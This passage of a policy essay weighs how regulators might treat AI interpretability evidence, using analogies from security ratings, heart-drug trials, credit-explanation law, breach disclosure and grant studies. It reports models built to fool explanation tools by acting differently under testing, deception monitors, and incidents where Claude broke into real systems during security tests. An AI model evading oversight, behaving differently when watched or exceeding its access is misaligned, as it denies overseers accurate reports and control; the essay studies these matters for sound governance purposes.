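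Evaluation was unpredictable even in the lower classes. A 1982 draft of the criteria had named IBM's RACF, an add-on that controlled access to files, as an example of a C2 product. Two years later the evaluators rated it C1, apparently because it didn't stop new files from containing data left over from deleted ones. Lipner thinks IBM should have expected that, but other decisions were harder to foresee. The published version had dropped the draft's examples, and most of the evaluators had not written the criteria. In an online discussion in 1988, one evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant". Evaluators also began asking C2 applicants for detailed design documents. Companies hired people to write these documents, which their own programmers didn't use.

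The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) explains that evaluators looked at documentation, working practices and even the developers' security clearances because testing and verification weren't mature enough to measure directly how far a system deserved trust. Two identical products could receive different ratings if only one came with the right evidence. An AI auditor who can't tell whether an explanation of a model is true might likewise grade the report on its length and polish.

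In July 1987 the government tried to create demand for systems at the bottom of the scale. NTISSC's *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987), from a federal information security committee, gave agencies five years to bring shared systems that held classified or sensitive information up to C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Agencies could make written exceptions if the change was too costly, technically unsound or too disruptive. Evaluations across all classes rose from 3 in 1989 to 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline, and most major companies put their standard operating systems through evaluation.

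The Orange Book did achieve something. Individual logins, security records and user-controlled access are now ordinary features of operating systems, though Lipner leaves open whether companies would have added them anyway. According to the National Academies, the Orange Book also prompted much of the work to make Unix more secure. But when independent researchers began publishing security holes in commercial software in the late 1990s, evaluated products turned out to be no harder to attack than others. In 2014 the programme's American successor concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book probably did more harm than good, partly because its criteria drew researchers into unproductive work.

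C2 required features that companies knew how to build and inspectors could check, whereas A1 required an immature form of proof, and only four A1 evaluations succeeded in 15 years. Companies could ignore A1, so its history can't show what would have happened if it had been compulsory. With so few specialists, agencies would probably have had to grant exceptions or stop buying computers.

### The heart drugs that improved the wrong number

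A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these beats sometimes turn into a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed extra beats, so it seemed that the drugs would save lives. The number of extra beats served as a surrogate endpoint for survival.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Its researchers recruited people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. Each patient first took one of the drugs for a trial period and continued to the main experiment only if it suppressed most of their extra beats. The researchers then randomly assigned 755 patients to keep taking encainide or flecainide and 743 to take a placebo.

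They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythms, but *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, puts the risk of such deaths among patients on the drugs at 3.6 times the placebo group's (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9).

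The surrogate failed even though every patient had shown the expected improvement in it, because a drug can affect survival in ways that don't involve extra beats. The drugs caused a net loss of about 48 lives per 1,000 patients. If suppressing the beats saved 10 lives per 1,000, the drugs' other effects must have killed about 58. A surrogate is reliable only if it captures nearly all of the treatment's effect on the real outcome. For the same reason, a clean reading from a deception detector is weak evidence of honesty once a developer has trained the model to produce one.

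A 1980 trial had already produced a warning. According to *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, Cowley and colleagues gave lorcainide, a related drug, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. Among the patients still available for testing at six weeks, 8% on lorcainide had severe rhythm problems, compared with 38% on placebo. But nine patients on the drug had died, compared with one on placebo. Cowley and colleagues concluded that the drug was effective against irregular rhythms and noted that they hadn't designed the trial to measure survival. They didn't publish it until 1993, when they presented it as an example of publication bias.

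Doctors may have overreacted to CAST as well. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines extended the warning from heart attack survivors to people with many other heart conditions, without relevant data. Most CAST patients also hadn't had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. A failed test of an interpretability tool should likewise not be applied too broadly, since a tool that can't explain ordinary mistakes may still detect a planted secret.

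### Accepting a surrogate on condition

Waiting for proof of survival can also harm patients, as people with AIDS argued in the late 1980s. Many of them expected to die before a conventional trial could finish. In 1991 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the HIV drug didanosine largely because it raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. The following year the agency made this approach a general procedure called *accelerated approval*. A company can sell a drug for a serious illness if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in further trials, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trials fail to confirm it.

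CD4 counts were an imperfect surrogate. The Concorde trial, reported in 1994, compared early with delayed use of the drug zidovudine in 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms. Early treatment kept CD4 counts higher, but three-year survival was 92% in the early group and 94% in the delayed group. Viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, was a better surrogate. It measures the cause of the disease more directly, and trials of several drugs showed that patients whose viral load fell were less likely to become ill or die. By 2002 the FDA was accepting lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for full approval.

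Viral load became an accepted surrogate because researchers could compare it with illness and death in thousands of patients. Many other surrogates lack that evidence. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or better in only 20 of them, yet the FDA had converted 29 to full approval, sometimes based on another surrogate.

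Withdrawal can also be slow. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Congress responded to such delays in 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

### Duties to explain a decision

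Some laws already require companies to explain what their software does. The oldest such requirement, in the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation, gives rejected credit applicants the right to know the specific main reasons for the decision. Those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The official commentary describes two acceptable ways to find them in a scoring system. For example, a lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed. The commentary also allows any other method that produces substantially similar results. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using a complicated algorithm did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons.

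The commentary's first method works well when a score is a simple sum, because each factor contributes a fixed number of points. Modern models combine factors in more complicated ways. For example, a lender might approve anyone with either a high income or a clean credit history. It refuses an applicant with neither, then tries three reasonable ways to measure how much her income contributed to the refusal.

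| Method | Share of the refusal due to income |
|---|---|
| Start with the applicant and raise only her income | 100%, because she would now be approved |
| Start with a successful applicant who has both, and lower only the income | 0%, because the clean history is enough |
| Average over both orders of changing the two factors | 50% |

The calculations are all correct, but they answer different questions. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that popular explanation methods often disagree about real models too. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered such conflicts and had no principled way to resolve them.

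An explanation can also be false. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly determined a network's answer. Some produced very similar highlights after the researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers. Slack and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, attacked two widely used methods that test a model on many altered copies of a person's record. The altered copies tend to look unnatural, so the researchers built a model that could detect them. It discriminated by race on real records but not on the altered ones, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly only during the official test. As a result, the explanations attributed the model's decisions to harmless factors.

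European law is broader than the American credit rules but less specific. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) calls this perhaps the first regulation of AI and notes that people often describe it, not quite accurately, as a right to explanation.

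In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice clarified the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. If the company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would weigh both sides' interests.

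The court's suggestion avoids much of the trouble with explanation methods, because anyone with access to the system can change the data and run it again without a theory of what happens inside the model. The refused applicant in the example would also learn that either a higher income or a clean history would have been enough. But this kind of test is much less informative about a hidden goal.

The EU AI Act includes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision. The act originally scheduled most of its high-risk rules for August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, because the technical standards describing how to comply weren't ready.

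### What provisional acceptance would require

A regulator could treat interpretability evidence as the FDA treats a new surrogate endpoint, accepting it for a limited time while someone tests it against real outcomes. The regulator would first need a good reason to expect the evidence to predict something important. Success at finding planted flaws is a start, but a method would have to succeed on many kinds of flaws, planted in many ways, because the *AuditBench* results changed so much with the training method.

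The confirming study is much harder to design for AI interpretability. CAST's researchers had 89 deaths to count. If developers released 20 frontier models a year and 2% went on to cause a disaster, researchers would have to wait about 50 years to collect 20 disasters, and nobody wants those disasters to happen.

They could instead study ordinary failures, such as the strange behaviour that developers regularly investigate in their models. A regulator could arrange for half of these cases, chosen at random, to be investigated with an interpretability tool and the other half with only ordinary tests and the same budget. An investigation would succeed if the investigator named a cause and removing it stopped the behaviour. If ordinary tests succeeded in 30% of cases and the tool raised this to 45%, a study would need about 160 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.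 A few large companies working together could realistically provide that many. The result would still be a surrogate for preventing disasters, but a better one than finding planted flaws.

Public money would probably have to fund this study. A drug company funds confirmatory trials because it wants to keep selling the drug, whereas researchers usually publish interpretability methods for anyone to use. The delays over Makena also suggest that acceptance should lapse on a fixed date unless the study succeeds, so that the regulator doesn't have to fight to withdraw it.

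Until then, a regulator could limit the damage from a bad method by requiring further tests when its results are worrying, but not waiving any tests when they are clean. False alarms would waste time and money, and might delay a useful model. But a developer could no longer get a dangerous model approved by producing a convincing but mistaken explanation.

### Voluntary standards

Congress is considering a more cautious approach. In June 2026 the House Science Committee passed H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The center would support voluntary standards for making AI systems more secure and reliable, with interpretability among the areas covered. It would also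 assess whether companies are adopting the standards and what obstacles they face. The bill authorises $20 million a year but gives the center's director no power to make or enforce rules.

If a voluntary standard recommends a poor technique, companies can ignore it and the center can revise it. Nobody has to keep an obsolete tool running to stay in business, whereas the developers of the endorsed verification tools had to keep theirs running to stay on the official list. But companies can ignore a good standard just as easily. The Orange Book's higher classes were optional for most buyers, and hardly any chose them.

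Hadfield proposes a national registry, which falls between a voluntary standard and a required method. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government and confidentially disclose how they had trained and tested them and what risks they knew about, but they wouldn't have to meet a standard or run a particular test. Business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, and the government could suspend a registration if it discovered a serious danger. Officials would gradually learn which methods developers used and how well they worked, and could write better rules later.

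H.R. 9363 would make it harder to act on that kind of learning. The center would run a measurement research programme and could evaluate models with their developers' agreement, so it would be a natural place to organise a confirming study. But the bill would forbid federal, state and local governments from regulating a company's related activities using information the company gave the center. This might persuade companies to share more. But if the data a company shared showed that an interpretability method reliably caught dangerous flaws, no regulator could use those data to require the company to apply it.

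## Before-and-after comparisons: what disclosure rules change

Researchers can study whether a disclosure rule changes anything beyond what companies publish, because governments have introduced such rules in different places at different times. The most useful evidence comes from laws that require companies to notify people whose data they have lost, and from rules that require medical researchers to register a trial before its results are known.

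### How a comparison isolates the effect of a rule

Suppose reports of identity theft rise from 80 to 90 per 100,000 people in a state that passes a disclosure law. The law seems to have failed. But if reports rose from 70 to 85 over the same years in a similar state without a law, it may have prevented part of the increase. Economists call this calculation *difference in differences*:

effect = (change with the rule) − (change without it) = (90 − 80) − (85 − 70) = −5

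The calculation assumes that both states would have followed the same trend without the law. That assumption fails if the first state passed another relevant law at the same time, or acted because its problem was growing unusually fast. Companies that operate in both states may also improve their security everywhere, which hides some of the law's benefit. Disclosure rules also lead companies to reveal more breaches, so the recorded number can rise even while security improves.

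For that reason, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, looked at identity theft instead of breaches. They used complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, by which time 45 states had adopted disclosure laws. According to a draft, the study follows all 50 states over 16 half-year periods, subtracts each state's usual level and the national trend, and adjusts for unemployment, other kinds of fraud and laws on credit freezes. When a state adopted its law seems to have had little to do with how much identity theft it suffered, which makes the states with and without a law easier to compare. Joe Simitian, who helped introduce California's law, credited its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

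Romanosky and colleagues concluded that state data breach notification laws reduced identity theft from breaches by an average of 6.1%. The draft had estimated 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%, and an early version using data up to 2007 had found only about 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. Stricter laws did not reduce identity theft more than lenient ones.

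*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses about twenty years of the same complaints to study individual provisions. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that hadn't, chosen to match that state's record before adoption.

| Provision | Average change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
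| Also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Meet a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Cover encrypted data | −11.5% |
| Let victims sue | −3.4% |
| Report even breaches the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

Regulators and credit agencies have more expertise than most consumers, which Kesari thinks is why notifying them makes a difference. The increase in the last row is harder to explain. People who receive many letters about trivial breaches may stop reading them, though Kesari can't show this with his data. He also warns that complaints capture only a fraction of identity theft and that some of his comparison groups were poorly matched.

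Other researchers have found no benefit. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, detected no fall in the number or size of breaches, or in misuse of the stolen data over the longer term. The laws brought more breaches to light, which could hide an improvement in the breach counts but doesn't easily explain the result on misuse. Greenwood and Vaaler suspect that standards were too inconsistent and that too little of the information reached the public. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled". Breach notification seems to have had little or no effect, and it probably works better when the information goes to somebody who can act on it.

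### Registration made results look worse

Medical trials usually measure many outcomes, which gives researchers many chances to find a significant result by luck. If a useless drug is tested on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Registration makes researchers name the main outcome in advance, which is meant to prevent them from choosing it after they see the results.

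*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing, but none of the earlier ones.

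Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations for the lower success rate. The later trials weren't tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods compared the drug with a placebo. Industry was involved in nearly all the later trials, which should have produced more favourable results, if anything. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one, so if their researchers had been free to choose the main result, the success rate might have looked much as it did before.

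This before-and-after comparison, however, has no group of unregistered trials from the later period. Ordinary heart care also improved over those decades, which may have left less room for a new drug to help. The public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, but Kaplan and Irvin list 18 of the 25 later trials as first funded before then. Most of the researchers must therefore have registered a trial that was already planned or running. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes when they wrote up the results, but it can't have improved those trials' original design.

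If Kaplan and Irvin are right, fewer trials reported success because the published record became more honest, not because the drugs got worse. A rule requiring developers to report every interpretability test would probably have the same effect, and a minister who judged the rule by the number of reported successes would conclude that it had harmed the field.

For a disclosure rule to work, researchers also have to obey it. Under a 2007 law, researchers running many American clinical trials must post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Researchers had posted results on time for 41% of them and either on time or late for 64%. The government could fine offenders more than $10,000 a day but had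 not fined anyone. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how many results would have appeared without the law.

### The outcome nobody measured

A disclosure rule can affect what companies do, how trustworthy the published evidence is, and how much research takes place. The breach studies are about what companies do and the trial studies are about the evidence, but none of them measures the amount of research. Romanosky and colleagues expected breach disclosure laws to work partly by making companies invest in security, but they had no data on that investment and could only look for its effect on crime.

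This is a serious gap for interpretability, because a government would want the rule mainly to produce more and better research. The breach laws are also a loose analogy, because companies already knew how to encrypt a database and could be embarrassed into doing it. An embarrassed developer can hire more interpretability researchers, but that doesn't ensure their methods will work.

A direct test would be difficult because there is no unaffected group of companies to use as a comparison. Kesari could compare fifty states that acted in different years, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, they sell them everywhere, and the same state laws apply to most of them from the same day.

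### What the new AI rules make developers publish

Three sets of rules now cover most frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, amended to resemble SB 53, is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Developers with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
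| Published | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments | Much the same | Summaries of the safety framework and model report, where needed to manage risk |
| Given to government | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety incidents within 72 hours | The full framework, a full report on each model, and serious incidents |
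| Duty to report how interpretability was used | No | No | No |

SB 53 requires developers to describe how they test for dangerous abilities, how far outside evaluators took part, and how they manage the risk that a model used inside the company escapes oversight. Interpretability could be relevant to each answer, but a developer can answer fully without mentioning it. The EU code comes a little closer to covering interpretability because its examples of emerging safety measures include making a model's written reasoning transparent, but that involves reading what the model writes rather than examining its activations.

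The American laws rely mainly on the public to read the reports, while the EU code sends the fullest version to a regulator. If Kesari's results carry over, the European arrangement is more likely to change conduct. SB 53 has one useful safeguard against secrecy. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. They also face penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, which includes making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, though the law allows statements that are vague but true.

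### What developers report without being asked

Developers were publishing *system cards*, reports that accompany a new model and describe how it was tested, before any of these rules applied. In September 2025, Anthropic announced that its card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first to include tests based on interpretability, among them the experiment that suppressed the model's recognition that it was being tested. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, also described looking inside the model to investigate odd behaviour. Anthropic started reporting this work before SB 53 was in force, so the practice can't be credited to the law.

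OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, relied mainly on the model's written reasoning. A monitor found signs of deception in 2.1% of answers, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. Both companies disclosed something useful, but readers cannot compare the 8% rate of harmful behaviour in Anthropic's staged tests with the 2.1% rate in OpenAI's sample of conversations. When a card has no interpretability results, readers also cannot tell whether the company ran no such tests, ran them and learned nothing, or learned something it preferred to keep quiet.

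The gaps are wider across the industry. According to *The perilous state of frontier AI*, a forum essay, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that frontier laboratories consistently report capability scores but leave most safety benchmarks blank. Standardised disclosures would at least replace those blanks with answers. Moreira Tomei and colleagues want such disclosures to cover interpretability, among other subjects, so that insurers, auditors and investors can compare companies.

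### What METR could see and the public couldn't

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports with access to unpublished material. Its reviews are the closest thing to an experiment on withheld information, because outsiders can compare the published reports with the judgement of reviewers who had read more.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its second company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of it for security specialists, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also admitted that one of its safety filters had an eleven-month gap that it hadn't noticed earlier. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with revealing a good deal that it didn't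 have to. He discusses, among other things, AI agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

METR staff then reviewed the chapter on misalignment, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

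The public report gave the rating, which METR broadly accepted, but didn't show how little that rating depended on knowing what the models were like inside. This matters for interpretability policy because models' limited ability will stop being reassuring as they improve. Examples withheld from the public version also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

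Two weeks later METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, with much wider access than before but much less freedom to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...", which is a legitimate reason but also a commercial one.

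*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) shows how a small difference in wording between the public and private versions of an Anthropic report can hide uncertainty. The public version described the company's research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out Anthropic's doubt about whether the speedup was below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

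Giving the evaluator more access therefore didn't give everyone else more information. Earlier reviews had involved less secrecy. METR's March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 drew on a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, noted that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Redactions grew when the subject was the one competitors most wanted to know about. Interpretability results may also be redacted more heavily if they start to help companies build better models.

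Preparing for outside review has changed a company's conduct in at least one case. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, which had not yet read any of them, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

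The reviews can improve the published argument too. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported a conclusion in its previous risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version. It is much harder to tell whether any of this led to more interpretability research. Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was turning towards near-term safety work about six weeks after the October review, but it had several other reasons for the change.

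### Does disclosure start a race to the top?

In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top". Anthropic hopes to raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, and he thinks this works far better if that company is at the frontier. As evidence, he lists sacrifices Anthropic has made, including backing SB 53 and adopting strict safeguards against biological misuse.

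The theory predicts that rivals will copy the disclosures, and outsiders can check whether they do. Three of Anthropic's rivals joined METR's pilot, but they may have done so because of political pressure or because refusing would have looked bad. The blank safety benchmarks are evidence against the prediction. The part of the theory about staying at the frontier is also convenient for a company that wants to be there anyway.

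Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, the critic Amodei was answering, raised a more awkward example. Anthropic has a voluntary safety policy and a separate "frontier compliance framework" written for California's law. Calvin calls the framework weaker and objects that it contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. A company that can be fined for breaking its published promises has good reason to promise less, so a legal duty to publish may maintain a minimum standard but also weaken the written commitments of careful companies.

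A badly written disclosure rule will most likely produce boilerplate. "We use a range of techniques, including interpretability where appropriate" would be true of nearly every developer and would help nobody. Researchers tend to write boilerplate too. In a pilot, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The pilot had only ten papers and one coder, and the true share with such a check could be as high as 28%, which would still be low.

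Selective reporting is harder to spot, because every published statement may be accurate. The heart trials suggest remedying this by making people commit to a question before they know the answer. Developers may also look less hard for problems if they have to publish what they find, as in the earlier example of unraveling. The discovery of the fourth break-in is a counterexample, but Anthropic had chosen to invite METR in. A company that discloses only because it must could react differently, and might need some protection from punishment for the problems it reports.

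### A disclosure item that names no method

A regulator could add a short item on interpretability to the reports that developers already file. It might read:

> For each claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability or tendency, state whether any of your evidence came from examining the model's internal computations. "None" is an acceptable answer. Also state what question you were trying to answer and which result you decided in advance would count against the claim. Report how often the same procedure found known flaws and how often it raised a false alarm. Report how many such examinations you ran on this model, including those that failed or gave unclear results, and what you changed as a result. State who outside the company checked the work, what they could see, and what kind of evidence you have withheld from publication. In confidence, report how much staff time and computing you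 spent on interpretability research this year.

The disclosure item would apply equally to a probe, a natural language autoencoder or a method not yet invented. A developer that did no interpretability work could comply with one word, but would have to write it beside each safety claim, where customers and officials would see it.

The third question does most to defeat boilerplate. Imagine a developer that tried its procedure on 40 models with planted flaws and found 6 of them, and on 40 sound models and wrongly flagged 3. It then ran the procedure on its new model, which came out clean. If an official had thought there was a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, the clean result should lower that only slightly:

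(0.10 × 0.85) / (0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90 × 0.925) ≈ 9.3%

Without the two error rates, the developer could have written only that it looked inside the model and found nothing wrong, which sounds far more reassuring. Even these figures make the method look better than it is if accidental flaws are harder to find than planted ones, so the regulator should ask which kind the developer tested it on.

Committing to a result in advance would be awkward for exploratory work, where researchers often don't know what they are looking for. They could still report such work if they labelled it exploratory and didn't present it as a test the model had passed. Developers will also object that detailed answers would reveal their methods to rivals or help a model evade them. Navaie's proposed code addresses this with four levels of disclosure. A simpler version would send full answers to the regulator and an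 outside evaluator, and publish a summary. METR's November report is a good example for the summary to follow, because it included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least knew what was missing.

Answers to the last question would provide the missing data on research volume. Companies might relabel ordinary engineering as interpretability, so an evaluator would have to check a sample of the projects counted in the totals. A regulator could start collecting these figures a year before the rest of the item took effect. That would provide a baseline, which the studies of breach laws lacked for security spending, though there would still be no comparison group.

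## Funding studies: grants, computing time and access to models

Most grant programmes reject some applicants who almost won, and these applicants provide a comparison group that disclosure rules lack. Economists have compared them with winners to measure the effects of research funding in energy and medicine. Interpretability researchers also need computing time and permission to look inside models, but there is much less evidence on the effects of providing these.

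### Just above and just below the line

A plain comparison of winners with losers would flatter almost any grant programme, since reviewers try to pick applicants who would do well anyway. The usual remedy is called *regression discontinuity*. Reviewers rank the applicants, and the budget determines how far down the list the money goes. The last applicant to win and the first to lose are probably about equally good, so the grant is the likeliest reason for any gap that opens between them later. In its simplest form, the calculation fits

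later success = a + b × rank + effect × (1 if funded, 0 if not)

The b term accounts for the tendency of better-ranked applicants to do better even without a grant. Any remaining jump at the funding line is the effect of the grant.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) applied this method to the US Department of Energy's grants to small firms. An early grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014), estimated that the chance rose from 10% to 19%.

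Howell (2019), *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, a report for the department, has the fullest figures. It covers more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. The average competition had 11 applicants and fewer than two winners, and officials ranked the firms without knowing where the cutoff for awards would fall.

| | Early grant (up to $150,000) | Later grant (up to $1 million) |
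|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Nine months of proof-of-concept work | Two years of larger demonstrations |
| Patents, weighted by later citations | Up about 250%, from an average of 12 | Up about 100%, from an average of 20 |
| Employees | Up 19% | No significant effect |
| Revenue | Up 15% | No significant effect |
| Comparison | Firms near the line | All winners with all losers |

On these figures, the early grant led to about 30 extra citation-weighted patents for $150,000 and the later one to about 20 for $1 million, roughly a tenfold difference per dollar. The later grant's figures are less trustworthy because its competitions had too few applicants to compare those just above and below the funding cutoff. If anything, its figures should be too favourable, because the winners were probably better firms to begin with.

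This evidence does not establish that small grants work and large ones don't, because the rules for the second grant seem to have screened out some of the best candidates. In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary of her research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that almost 40% of the winners of the first grant never applied for the second. Firms that had raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply. The second grant was closed to firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. A large second grant with better rules might have done more.

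The early grant also helped young firms and newcomers most. Its effect on patents shrank by about 20% with each previous award a firm had won, and seven companies had each applied more than 50 times. An agency funding interpretability could reasonably start with many small grants to people who have never held one, then let the successful ones change direction without losing their place in line for further funding. Patents would be a poor measure of their success because interpretability researchers seldom seek them.

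### Where the benefits turn up

Each institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds applications in order of score until its money runs out. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018) used that rule to study whole areas of research instead of single applicants. If 20 applications on cell signalling in cancer score close to the funding cutoff, about 10 should win by luck alone. If 13 win, the area has received a windfall of three grants that had little to do with its scientific promise. They compared areas with larger and smaller windfalls, and followed citations from grants to papers to company patents between 1980 and 2012.

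An extra $10 million for a research area produced 2.7 additional private patents, or about one for every two or three grants. This figure accounts for the possibility that public money displaces company research. Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

If interpretability follows a similar pattern, anyone who counts only the intended results will undervalue grants. For example, a method for finding hidden goals might turn out to be most useful for repairing coding errors. Such spillovers are an argument for grants over prizes, since a prize pays only for the result its sponsor thought of. But the NIH estimate comes from a mature field in which companies already knew how to turn a biological finding into a drug, and interpretability has no comparable industry to apply its findings.

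### Support that tolerates failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and thought the third, altering a chosen gene in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They gave Capecchi the money but recommended dropping the third project. Capecchi put nearly all of his effort into it anyway, and when the grant came up for renewal in 1984 the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared the 2007 Nobel Prize for the work.

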